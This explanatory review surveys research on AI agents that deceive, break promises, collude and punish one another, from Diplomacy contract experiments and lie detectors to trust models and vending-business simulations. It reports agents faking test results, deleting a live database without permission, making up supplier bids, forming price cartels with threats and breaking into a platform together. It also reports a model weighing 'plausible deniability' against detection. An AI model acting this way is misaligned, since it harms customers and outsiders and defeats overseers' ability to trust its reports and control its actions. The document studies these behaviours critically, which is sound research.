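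An agent's false report harms whoever relies on it. Xu and colleagues mention a user of the coding platform Replit who reported in 2025 that its agent had made up data and test results to hide its failures and had deleted a live database without permission.

These rates can't be compared directly with those of Shi and colleagues, because giving a client a false report is a different act from breaking a promise to a rival. In both studies, though, a model's honesty in one situation was a poor predictor of its honesty in another. Agents in both studies also deceived without anyone telling them to, as they did in the resource game.

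### What the prompts and the plans leave open

Shi and colleagues did not tell their agents to lie, but they came close to inviting it with their prompts. They told every agent to "maximize your outcome", asked it to plan its action and its announcement separately, and later asked for its "ACTUAL action". They never said whether announcements were binding, so an agent could reasonably conclude that bluffing was part of the game, as it is in poker. Agents might break their word much less often if the prompt asked them to keep it or described the other diners as colleagues, and Shi and colleagues propose testing explicit instructions about what announcements mean. But such wording would not guarantee honesty, because rewards alone can teach a model to deceive, as they did with the small model that learned to mislead GPT-OSS-120B.

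The premeditation rate has its own weakness, because the plan a model writes may not reflect whatever drives its choice. Shi and colleagues therefore call the rate self-reported. Their procedure also makes plans and actions more likely to agree, because the prompt for the final decision repeats the agent's plan. A model that tends to continue in line with its prompt would follow a plan to deceive for that reason alone. Low rates are informative because they occur even though the procedure favors agreement. GPT-5.2 had its plan in view in the volunteering game too, but when it broke a promise there, its written plan had included doing so less than 5 percent of the time.

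Newer models have replaced all three that Shi and colleagues tested, so the exact percentages are probably out of date. The restaurant figures depended on which model took part, so a new release could raise or lower them. The dependence on circumstances looks more durable, since two later models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.6-Sol, still deceived far more often when they had a reason to.

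## How can agents detect deceivers and limit the damage?

Agents can punish a co-player for breaking its word, but only after the first breach. To avoid a loss from the first breach, they can consider whether the speaker would gain from lying, or compare its statement with what others report.

### Contracts between Diplomacy players

The founding experiment on punishing broken promises used Diplomacy, the game Cicero played, but its agents negotiated through formal contracts instead of conversation. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) started with agents that had learned to play without communicating, first by imitating human games and then by reinforcement learning. Each agent had one neural network that suggested moves and another that estimated every player's chance of winning from a given position. The researchers kept both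 networks fixed and added a way to negotiate.

A contract limits what two players may do in the coming turn. In the simpler version of the experiment, the only contract was a peace treaty, under which neither player attacks the other's units or supply centres or helps anyone else do so. An agent simulated the next turn with and without the treaty, and offered the treaty if it raised the agent's chance of winning. The treaty took effect if both players offered it.

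In the other version, a contract listed every move that both players would make:

1. An agent sampled possible moves for itself and a partner, combined them into candidate contracts and simulated the results.
2. It offered each partner the contract with the largest product of gains, following the Nash bargaining solution. It measured these gains against what each side could get without the deal, including from a deal with somebody else.
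3. Every agent then chose one contract from those it had offered or received, and a contract took effect only if both parties chose it.

An agent that offered a one-sided deal would probably lose its partner to a rival with a better offer.

When contracts were binding, negotiators using full contracts won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents, and those using peace treaties won up to 56 percent more often. Their advantage grew with the number of other negotiators in the game.

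### Deviators and sanctions

Agreements in Diplomacy aren't binding, so Kramár and colleagues next let some agents break them. They tested two kinds of deviator and two defences.

| Agent | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple deviator | Signs contracts, then chooses its moves as if it hadn't | Wins significantly more often than agents that keep their contracts |
| Conditional deviator | Assumes its partner will comply, and breaks the contract if it expects to gain | Wins two to three times as often as agents that keep their contracts |
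| Shunning agent | Signs nothing more with a player that broke a contract with it | Greatly reduces the conditional deviator's advantage, and in some line-ups reverses it |
| Sanctioning agent | Tries to lower that player's chance of winning for the rest of the game | Wins more often than conditional deviators when sanctioning agents outnumber them |

A sanctioning agent picks the move that maximises its own chance of winning minus the deviator's. Suppose one move would give each of them a 20 percent chance, while another would give the agent 17 percent and the deviator 10. An ordinary negotiator would choose the first move, but a sanctioning agent would choose the second, giving up 3 percentage points of its own chance to reduce the deviator's by 10.

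Under both defences, an agent reacts only when a co-player breaks a contract with it. The agents don't warn each other, so a deviator can cheat each of its six co-players once before all of them have turned against it.

### A deviator that waits

The simple and conditional deviators provoke retaliation early in the game. Kramár and colleagues therefore built a third deviator that learned when to break a contract. It kept every contract until the immediate gain from a breach was above one threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate was below another. The researchers searched for the thresholds that let it win most often against six sanctioning agents.

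| | Peace treaties | Full contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Advantage in wins over sanctioning agents | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Average turn of the breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 | 110 |
| Share of those games that the deviator won | 53.1% | 52.6% |

Sanctions therefore removed almost all the profit from breaking contracts, and with it almost all the breaches. The few that remained came late, when the victims had little time or strength left to respond. People who play Diplomacy sometimes do the same, keeping their promises until one decisive betrayal. The deviator won a high proportion of these games, but it waited for positions in which it was already strong, so the betrayal may not have caused the wins. A deviator that considered more than two features of the position might find better moments to break a contract.

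Sanctioning lowers an agent's own payoff only when others break their contracts, and the loss is large when many do. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents is only close to an equilibrium, since its members have some incentive to stop sanctioning or to break contracts themselves. Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, suggest that a reputation system or repeated games against the same opponents may be needed to keep cooperation from eroding.

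### Sanctions among language models

Kramár and colleagues built a tendency to retaliate into their agents. Advantage Alignment can train a language model to respond greedily when others are greedy, but models without such training don't reliably use or respond to sanctions. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) let agents pay to punish each other after each round of a public goods game. This option raises people's contributions in the final round by about twelve tokens, but it didn't raise the language-model agents' contributions at any model size. Punished agents also showed almost no tendency to punish others in the next round, whereas human free riders often retaliate.

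Agents in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) broke contracts when it was convenient. Forbidding breaches in the prompt, or telling agents how a breach would affect repeated dealings, made them more reliable but often substantially reduced the value they got from their contracts. The paper concludes that agents will need real institutional incentives, because their owners may also profit from a breach.

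Researchers have since returned to Diplomacy with language models that negotiate in ordinary sentences. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tracked the promises each model made while playing France in eight games. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the smallest share of its promises and Kimi K2 the largest, but there was no clear relationship between a model's size and its reliability. Promises to support another player's move or join an attack were the least reliable. Agents can use such records to decide whom to punish, but the records can't protect a deceiver's first victim.

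### Who would gain from a lie?

A player that receives an offer can ask what the other side would gain by breaking the deal if the player kept it. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns this question into a detector for Diplomacy. The detector uses counterfactual reinforcement learning, meaning that it applies a trained agent's estimates of future reward, in this case Cicero's, to moves that nobody has made yet.

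The detector first translates a message into the moves that the sender requests and the moves that it promises. Cicero's policy supplies the moves that each side might make without the deal. Cicero's value function then estimates the payoffs from different combinations of these moves, which the detector uses to calculate three quantities:

- **Bait** is what the receiver gains by complying, if the sender keeps its promise.
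- **Switch** is what a compliant receiver loses if the sender breaks its promise.
- **Edge** is what a sender that breaks its promise gains from the receiver's compliance.

For example, a co-player might propose mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, or a joint stag hunt, to an agent that was going to defect or hunt hare. A dishonest co-player would defect or hunt hare itself after making this proposal.

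| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| **Bait** | 2 − 3 = −1 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| **Switch** | 2 − 0 = 2 | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| **Edge** | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 − 1 = 2 |

All three quantities are positive in the stag hunt, which makes the offer look suspicious even though the co-player would earn 4 by keeping its promise and only 3 by breaking it. None of the quantities includes that comparison, so they are better measures of how much damage a lie could do than of how likely the lie is.

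The detector uses a classifier that combines these numbers with a numerical representation of the message's wording. Wongkamjan and colleagues trained it on fewer than 2,000 messages from human games and tested it on 1,000 other messages, 80 of which the senders had marked as lies. For comparison, they asked a language model to judge the messages in two ways. Precision is the share of flagged messages that were lies, and recall is the share of lies that the method flagged.

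| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual detector | 0.950 | 0.238 |
| Detector with hand-corrected translations | 0.960 | 0.300 |
| Language model judging each message directly | 0.095 | 0.551 |
| Language model comparing promised with predicted moves | 0.147 | 0.065 |

The detector flagged about 20 messages, and only one was true. The language model that judged messages directly caught more than half of the lies, but it also flagged 412 true messages. Since 8 percent of the messages were lies, its precision of 9.5 percent is barely better than flagging messages at random. It often treated any difference between a proposal and Cicero's predicted moves as a sign of deceit, although a player usually has many reasonable moves. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, so this comparison is weak evidence of how well current models would do.

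Wongkamjan and colleagues had hoped for high recall, so that the detector would make people stop and think about any doubtful offer. It missed 61 of the 80 lies, and 41 of the missed lies contained no explicit proposal for it to evaluate. For this reason it can't catch false excuses or pretended loyalty, and it would also miss the silences and vague answers that many AI agents use instead of outright lies. An incentive to lie makes a statement less credible but doesn't show that it is false. The detector's one false alarm was about a promise to Russia that the player controlling Germany kept, despite having something to gain from betrayal.

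The detector did less well on a larger collection of games between people and Cicero. Human reviewers checked the promises it flagged against the senders' later moves and confirmed 73 percent as deceptive. They confirmed 28 percent of those flagged by the language model that compared promised and predicted moves. The method also needs a good estimate of what every outcome is worth to both sides. Cicero provides one for Diplomacy, but a buyer negotiating with an unfamiliar supplier has nothing comparable. People use rougher versions of the same check. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites evidence that they find scientific research less credible when they learn a private sponsor paid for it.

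### Four scouts, one of them a liar

A listener that can't tell who would gain from a lie can still check whether reports agree. Anthropic tested this with a listener that made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, in a world it could not see. Four scripted scouts described overlapping parts of that world, and one of them lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered to the decisions. Nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but it could find out when the liar contradicted the others.

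Anthropic compared the models with two simple programs. One averaged all the reports, and the other excluded the liar as soon as two other scouts contradicted it. Newer models came closer to the second program. As the liar lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 0.85, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 0.62.

A listener that always sides with the majority would do well here, but badly in Anthropic's other test of trust. That test used a hidden profile, a social psychology task in which a group has all the facts it needs but no single member has them all. Four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the decisive facts were known only to individual agents. To succeed, an agent had to recognise that its private information mattered and say so, and the others had to believe it over the apparent consensus.

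Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, while groups of other models did so 17 to 36 percent of the time, which is worse than the 50 percent expected from guessing between two options. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the decision itself was not too difficult. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) uses the same comparison to separate failures of discussion from failures of individual reasoning. According to *Consilience* (2026), longer discussions or larger groups do not reliably help, because the members still have to share facts that only one of them knows.

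### Why general suspicion doesn't help

Making a model more suspicious of claims that only one agent makes should help it with the scouts but hurt it in the hidden-profile task. Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so its advantage can't come from being more or less suspicious overall.

A listener needs to know where each report came from. Suppose three agents favour option A and one favours B. If the three have made separate observations, and each observation is four times as likely when A is right as when B is, their reports together favour A by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1. If all three are repeating the same observation, their reports favour A by only 4 to 1.

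Suppose the fourth agent has a private fact that favours B by 9 to 1. If the three observations are separate, the combined odds are 64 to 9 for A, which gives A an 88 percent chance of being right. If they are one shared observation, the odds are 4 to 9, and A's chance falls to 31 percent. A group that counts the same evidence three times will therefore reject a dissenter it should believe.

Cross-checking can expose the lying scout, who contradicts facts that others have observed. It can't verify a fact that only the speaker could have observed, like the one a dissenter adds in a hidden profile, and a liar could also claim to have such a fact. The listener then has to rely on the speaker's incentives and past record. Anthropic's hidden-profile groups had no liars, so the test doesn't show whether Mythos 5 can tell a well-informed dissenter from a dishonest one.

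### How much should one false report count?

Bayes' rule shows how far a listener should lower its trust in a source after a false report. Suppose one scout in four is a liar. An honest scout is wrong in 5 percent of its reports, and a liar in 50 percent. Two reliable scouts then show that a report was false. The probability that the scout who made it is honest is now

(0.75 × 0.05) / (0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.5) = 0.0375 / 0.1625 ≈ 0.23.

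One false report has cut trust from 75 to 23 percent, and a second would cut it to 3 percent. A true report raises trust more slowly, because liars also tell the truth half the time. After one false report, the scout needs four true reports in a row to bring trust back above 75 percent. These figures depend heavily on how often honest scouts make mistakes. If they are wrong 20 percent of the time, the first false report lowers trust only to 55 percent.

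A listener may not know which side of a contradiction is wrong. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026), which studies agents that pool their sensor detections, gives more weight to contradictions from reliable peers. It also excludes an agent's own reports from the evidence used to judge that agent, so a liar can't vouch for itself. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) scores each peer separately on how well it works and how far to believe what it says about others. It checks what a peer says about others against the listener's current opinion, which guards against slander but could also lead the listener to reject honest reports that are surprising.

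*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) describes the general form of this problem. A listener that isn't sure how a source works should use each signal to revise both its view of the world and its trust in the source. An unexpected report can therefore lower trust in its source before anyone contradicts it, which puts a truthful dissenter at a disadvantage.

### The cost of punishing an honest mistake

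Lower trust doesn't always justify punishment. In the running prisoner's dilemma at δ = 0.9, if an agent responds to an honest mistake by defecting permanently, it and its partner each lose an average of 9 points over the later rounds.

At 23 percent trust, the expected loss from breaking off is 0.23 × 9, or about 2.1 points. Breaking off is worthwhile only if staying with a liar would lose the agent more than 2.7 points, since 0.77 × 2.7 is also about 2.1. A partner that always defects takes 1 point a round from a cooperator, so an agent that expects to expose a liar within two rounds does better to wait. If honest partners are wrong 20 percent of the time, the threshold rises to 10.8 points, more than the 9 that a liar could take in the rest of the game.

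Permanent punishment also affects more honest partners over time. With an error rate of 5 percent, 64 percent of honest scouts make at least one mistake in 20 reports. Reciprocal strategies need some forgiveness for the same reason.

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested punishments in three simulated settings where agents competed to market products, ran rival chatbots or shared a fishery. Agents could report each other for breaking the rules. Half of the agents were prone to misbehave. Some of these had instructions to win at all costs. Others had no such instructions, but the researchers had fine-tuned them on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three settings.

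When any report was enough to remove its target, the fine-tuned agents falsely reported their competitors in the marketing and chatbot settings. Good agents were removed from those settings almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, the same agents mostly reported truthfully, apparently because they benefited when anyone who overfished was removed.

Ye and Steinhardt compared this system with four alternatives, using a small language model to check reports. They scored each system by how well it removed bad agents while keeping good ones. A score of 1 means the system did no better than removing agents at random. The table gives the lowest and highest scores across twelve combinations of setting and type of bad agent.

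| System | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Remove every reported agent | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Check each report first | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Check, and remove anyone who files a false report | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| Weight reports by the reporter's record | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| The same, with growing penalties for false reports | 1.77 | 4.47 |

Removing false reporters worked very well against agents that abused the system constantly. But the method also removed good agents because of honest mistakes and errors by the checking model, and in one setting it did worse than chance.

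The weighted systems start from a Bayesian estimate of each reporter's reliability. If *v* of its earlier reports were valid and *f* were false, the estimate is

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*).

A new agent's score starts at 2/3, and one false report lowers it to 1/2. However, an agent can keep some influence indefinitely by mixing true and false reports. If it sends two false reports for every true one, its score settles near 1/3.

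The system with growing penalties counts each false report more heavily than the last. If the first counts as 3, the second as 6 and the third as 9, an agent needs 6 valid reports to recover from one false report, but 36 to recover from three. An agent that makes an honest mistake therefore loses some influence for a while, whereas a habitual liar soon loses its influence. This system ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. Ye and Steinhardt note that a sophisticated agent could try to fool the language model that checks the reports, but they did not test this.

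### Knowing the saboteur and still failing to agree

A good estimate of trust helps only if an agent acts on it sensibly. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) found that models' accuracy fell sharply when they chose the wrong peer to rely on. A deceiver could exploit this by first building a good record, as the learning deviator did in Diplomacy.

Agents can also correctly identify which peers to trust and still gain little from it. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five parties negotiated 20 projects in a row. A deal needed four votes, and one party had the secret goal of making every negotiation fail. After each project, the agents updated their trust in each other, either with a formula much like the one above or with methods that left more of the judgment to the model. In the main setting, the honest agents ranked the saboteur last in at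 least 82.5 percent of their assessments by the fifth project with every method.

However, trust scores alone did not significantly raise the number of agreements. They helped when the researchers also told the agents how to use them, for example when voting. Agents running Grok 4.1 Fast that received both scores and instructions reached agreement 9 to 23 percentage points more often than agents without trust scores. Agents that received the instructions with random scores did not do significantly better, so the instructions alone do not explain the gain. Agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash benefited much less, although they identified the saboteur very reliably when they could choose their own criteria.

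Anthropic similarly concluded that its own models understand that sources have incentives and that a consensus can be wrong, but don't reliably act on this unless prompted. In the negotiations, some honest agents rejected acceptable offers from parties they trusted because they hoped for something better. Others were right to suspect a party but drew the wrong conclusion. One reasoned that the party it distrusted would vote no, "leading to the deal's failure regardless of my vote", but the deal needed only four votes, so the honest parties could have passed it without the saboteur.

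## Can training agents to cooperate, or to resist deceivers, backfire?

Agents that keep promises, spot cheats and punish them can use the same skills to protect a fishery or run a price cartel. Whether their cooperation is welcome depends on how it affects people outside the group, which neither tit-for-tat nor opponent shaping takes into account.

### A cartel as a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two vending machines stand side by side. Each buys drinks for $1, pays $2 a day in rent and charges either $2 or $3. If both charge $2, six people buy a drink, three from each machine. If both charge $3, two of the six go without, and each machine sells two drinks. If the prices differ, five people use the cheaper machine and one uses the other. The daily profits are exactly those of the running example:

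| | Rival charges $3 | Rival charges $2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Charge $3** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Charge $2** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating here means keeping the price at $3, so whatever makes cooperation rational in the running example also keeps the price up. This includes grim trigger and a reward that counts the rival's profit as well as the seller's own. But at $3, four customers each pay an extra $1. If the other two would have paid up to $2.50, each also misses out on a drink worth 50 cents more to them than the $2 it would otherwise have cost. In total, the customers lose $5 a day, while the sellers gain $2.

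A cartel with more members is harder to keep together. In the simplest case, all customers buy from the cheapest seller, and *n* sellers share the market equally at the high price. A seller that slightly undercuts the others gets *n* times its usual profit for one round and nothing in the price war that follows. Staying in the cartel is at least as good if 1/(1 − δ) ≥ *n*, so δ must be at least 1 − 1/*n*, which is 2/3 for three sellers and 7/8 for eight.

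### What happens when agents set prices

In 2020, the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello showed that simple learners can form such a cartel by themselves. Q-learning agents that set prices in a simulated market, with no way to communicate, learned to charge well above the competitive price. To find out why, the economists forced one agent to cut its price. The other cut its price in response, and over the following rounds both gradually raised their prices again. The agents had learned to punish undercutting and then forgive it, much as a good reciprocal strategy does.

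Language-model agents can collude without long training. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a market where all paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had explicitly agreed on price floors. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board.

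The price floors are clear evidence of collusion, but the matching prices are more ambiguous. Sellers with equal costs also charge equal prices when they compete hard, so distinguishing collusion from competition requires knowing how far the price was above cost, which Anthropic doesn't report. It also doesn't report what happened to an agent that undercut the rest, how many times it ran the experiment, or whether eight sellers found it harder to collude than three.

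In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), three sellers with a cost of 10 named prices for ten rounds, and the lowest price won the sale. The prompts never mentioned coordination. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices rose over the ten rounds or stayed at 15 or more.

| What the prompt contained | Collusive runs |
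|---|---|
| The rules and the goal of maximising profit | 1 of 5 |
| The same, plus advice to value long-term returns | 0 of 5 |
| The same advice, plus a patient, long-term personality | 3 of 5 |

Patient sellers should find it easier to sustain a cartel, but five runs per prompt are too few to confirm that they did. If patience made no difference, a gap as large as the one between no runs and three would still arise about one time in six. Huang and colleagues conclude that sellers can drift into collusion without an explicit channel for coordinating, although these sellers could send each other a short message every round. The researchers' definition of collusion also includes punishing a seller for undercutting, and a high price alone doesn't show that these sellers would have done so.

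In another of their experiments, reciprocity clearly hurt an outsider. Three agents each needed ten hours on a shared processor, but only 20 cheap hours were available. An agent that finished a stage could move one other agent to the front of the queue. In four of six trials, the first agent did this for the third and never for the second, sometimes explaining that it wanted an ally. The third often returned the favour, once writing, "By reciprocating, I solidify a powerful alliance." When the favour was free, these two tended to finish their work while the second could not.

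### Training agents to work together

Developers now train agents to work in groups, which may make such alliances more common. In the essay *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026), Anderson argues that training agents to avoid miscoordination may encourage collusion, and that training them to resist exploitation may encourage conflict.

Developers train some models as subagents, which carry out tasks that another agent assigns. Teams of subagents waste less effort, but an agent that has learned to take orders from other agents may also abandon its own task for one that a group gives it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to work independently on a security test cooperated without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some justified continuing by noting that their peers were doing the same.

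Anderson reports that OpenAI believes subagent training played an important part in making these agents defer to each other. But this is a developer's judgement about a single incident, and nobody has published a comparison with agents that lacked the training. Anderson also thinks the agents who found the group were probably already looking for ways to cheat. If so, the group may have attracted misbehaving agents more than it corrupted others. In a separate test, Claude agents cooperated without permission. Anderson would be less worried if subagent training explained both cases than if agents had learned that banding together is useful in general. A developer can change a training exercise more easily than it can remove a strategy that works.

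A second kind of training would reward each member of a team according to its contribution. Anderson expects this to encourage free-riding, false claims of credit and hiding work from teammates who might take credit for it. Anderson infers this from the incentives and gives no examples of it happening.

The third kind is competitive training, in which agents learn to make money or to withstand hostile agents. Anderson mentions the Claude agents that sabotaged each other over which programming language to use, but nobody varied their training, so we can't tell from this case what competitive training does. Better evidence comes from a simulated vending business.

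### Training agents to resist deceivers

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, runs two versions of this simulation. In Vending-Bench 2, one agent starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a simulated year, buying stock from suppliers that may be dishonest. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing machines at the same location and can email each other. Both versions score an agent by its final bank balance. According to an online profile titled *Andon Labs*, the prompt in one Arena test included a threat to shut down agents that performed badly, so these are tests of behaviour under heavy pressure.

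Anderson writes that Claude began to lie, form cartels, threaten rivals and refuse refunds in the Arena after Anthropic introduced training to resist adversarial agents, and that these behaviours disappeared when Anthropic removed that training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 supports only part of this. According to the card, the previous model, Opus 4.7, was trained in both business skills and robustness against adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training had contributed to "misaligned behavior including dishonesty" and left it out of Opus 4.8. The passage concerns Vending-Bench 2, where the agent has no rival sellers, and it doesn't mention cartels or threats. Because Anthropic removed both kinds of training together, it is also unclear which of them led to the misaligned behaviour.

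Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published the same day, confirms that the deception and power-seeking of earlier models had gone but that the price-fixing remained.

| | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Business and anti-adversary training | Yes | No |
| Deception and power-seeking | Yes | None found |
| Price-fixing | Yes | Yes, but less often |
| Final balance at maximum reasoning effort | $10,937 | $2,992 |
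| Final balance at high reasoning effort | $7,971 | $5,787 |

In one run, Opus 4.8 considered whether anyone might report it for collusion, decided that the rules allowed collusion, and raised its main drink prices by about 34 percent. It also often threatened a price war against agents that undercut an agreed price, warning one that it "would bleed out first in a race to the bottom". So the threats persisted too. They were the ordinary sanctions that hold a cartel together, which an agent can work out without special training.

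Andon Labs had already seen price cartels with the earlier Opus 4.6, which also counts against the idea that this training created them, though Anthropic doesn't say whether that model had the same training. The evidence that the training caused price-fixing is weak, but the evidence that it contributed to dishonesty is fairly good, since Anthropic reached that conclusion and the behaviour stopped in the next model.

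Removing the training led to worse results. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, and in one run it paid more than $9,000 for a worthless membership. Opus 4.7 also bargained suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Anthropic attributes the poorer results to weaker resistance to scams and weaker negotiating.

But Opus 4.8 made other mistakes, such as leaving its machine mostly empty. Andon Labs suspects a memory problem. At maximum effort, the model wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so it had to condense its record of earlier events more than twice as often and may have lost more information. It earned 73 percent less than Opus 4.7 at maximum effort, but 27 percent less at high effort, where this was less of a problem. The 27 percent gap is therefore the better guide to how much the removal reduced earnings.

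The system card also reports that Opus 4.8 was somewhat more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on LessWrong, gives the missing training as the likely reason. Anthropic makes that connection only for scams and negotiation.

The improvement in honesty did not last. Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 had lied to a supplier about a competing offer and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. That difference could be chance, though Fable 5 also sent other agents about six times as many emails, and a larger share of them were about coordinating. Andon Labs doesn't say how Anthropic trained Fable 5 for business. In May, Anthropic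 had said it was working on new training to improve business skills while keeping the model honest. Fable 5 may show that this is hard to do, or it may never have received that training.

General tests of alignment did not predict these results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 rates them about as aligned as Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 calls it the company's most aligned model yet on an automated audit. Days later, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Opus 5 was making up supplier bids in the vending simulation. Anderson points out that developers' system cards contain very few tests with more than one agent.

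### Keeping a promise to a cartel

In the test with Opus 5, the other sellers were GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). The cut lowered Sol's margin from 65 cents to 64 and could have won it most of its rivals' customers.

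Sol deceived its rivals, but customers benefited when it broke the agreement. An agent that always kept its word would have kept the price at $2.15. Training agents to keep every promise would therefore make cartels more stable, as would better methods for detecting and punishing those who break their word. The number of broken promises is also a poor measure of harm to outsiders. Vending Times (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements in this test, Sol two and Kimi one, but the harm depends on what those agreements were for.

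Refusing to join a cartel isn't proof of good intentions either, because a seller outside a cartel profits from undercutting it. In the vending example, the undercutting seller earns $3 while a seller that keeps the high price earns nothing. GPT-5.5 never accepted an offer to collude in the five Arena runs with Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, and it finished ahead of Fable 5. It could have been protecting customers or its own sales.

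### Can agents take outsiders into account?

In principle, designers can train an agent to cooperate only when outsiders don't lose too much. In the vending example, an agent rewarded for the sellers' total profit learns to fix prices, because raising both machines' prices from $2 to $3 adds $2 to that total. If the reward also counts the customers' $5 loss, the same price increase lowers the total by $3. The agent would still cooperate in the original prisoner's dilemma, where nobody else is affected. But its designer has to know who the outsiders are and how much they lose, and sellers rarely observe what a drink was worth to someone who didn't buy one.

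Warning agents against collusion or unfairness is simpler, but Huang and colleagues found that such warnings were often not enough when exploitation was still profitable and nothing in the environment prevented it. A regulator can instead change the incentives. Suppose it detects the vending cartel on 5 percent of days and fines each seller each time. The cartel earns each seller an extra $1 a day, so a fine above $20 makes it unprofitable on average. In the processor experiment, charging agents $80 to move an ally forward left only a temporary alliance and reduced how often two agents shut out the third, though six trials are weak evidence.

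An agent that behaves well to avoid a penalty may misbehave when it expects to escape one. Andon Labs found that when Opus 4.8 refused to do something unethical, it usually seemed to be concerned about the consequences, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered proposing it as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". It refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers encouraged it. Andon Labs speculates that what the model refuses to do depends on how easily others could detect it, not how much harm it does. Anderson similarly worries that training agents with a penalty whenever a monitor detects collusion may teach them to collude where the monitor can't detect it. These experiments didn't test either idea directly.

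The simulations are also limited because the models often realised that the customers weren't real. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". An agent that cared about real customers might reason the same way, so its behaviour here doesn't settle how it would treat them. A more informative experiment would give agents the same payoffs in two markets that are hard to tell from ordinary work, one where their cooperation harms outsiders and one where it doesn't. If the agents cooperated equally often in both, their cooperation would not depend on whether it harmed outsiders.
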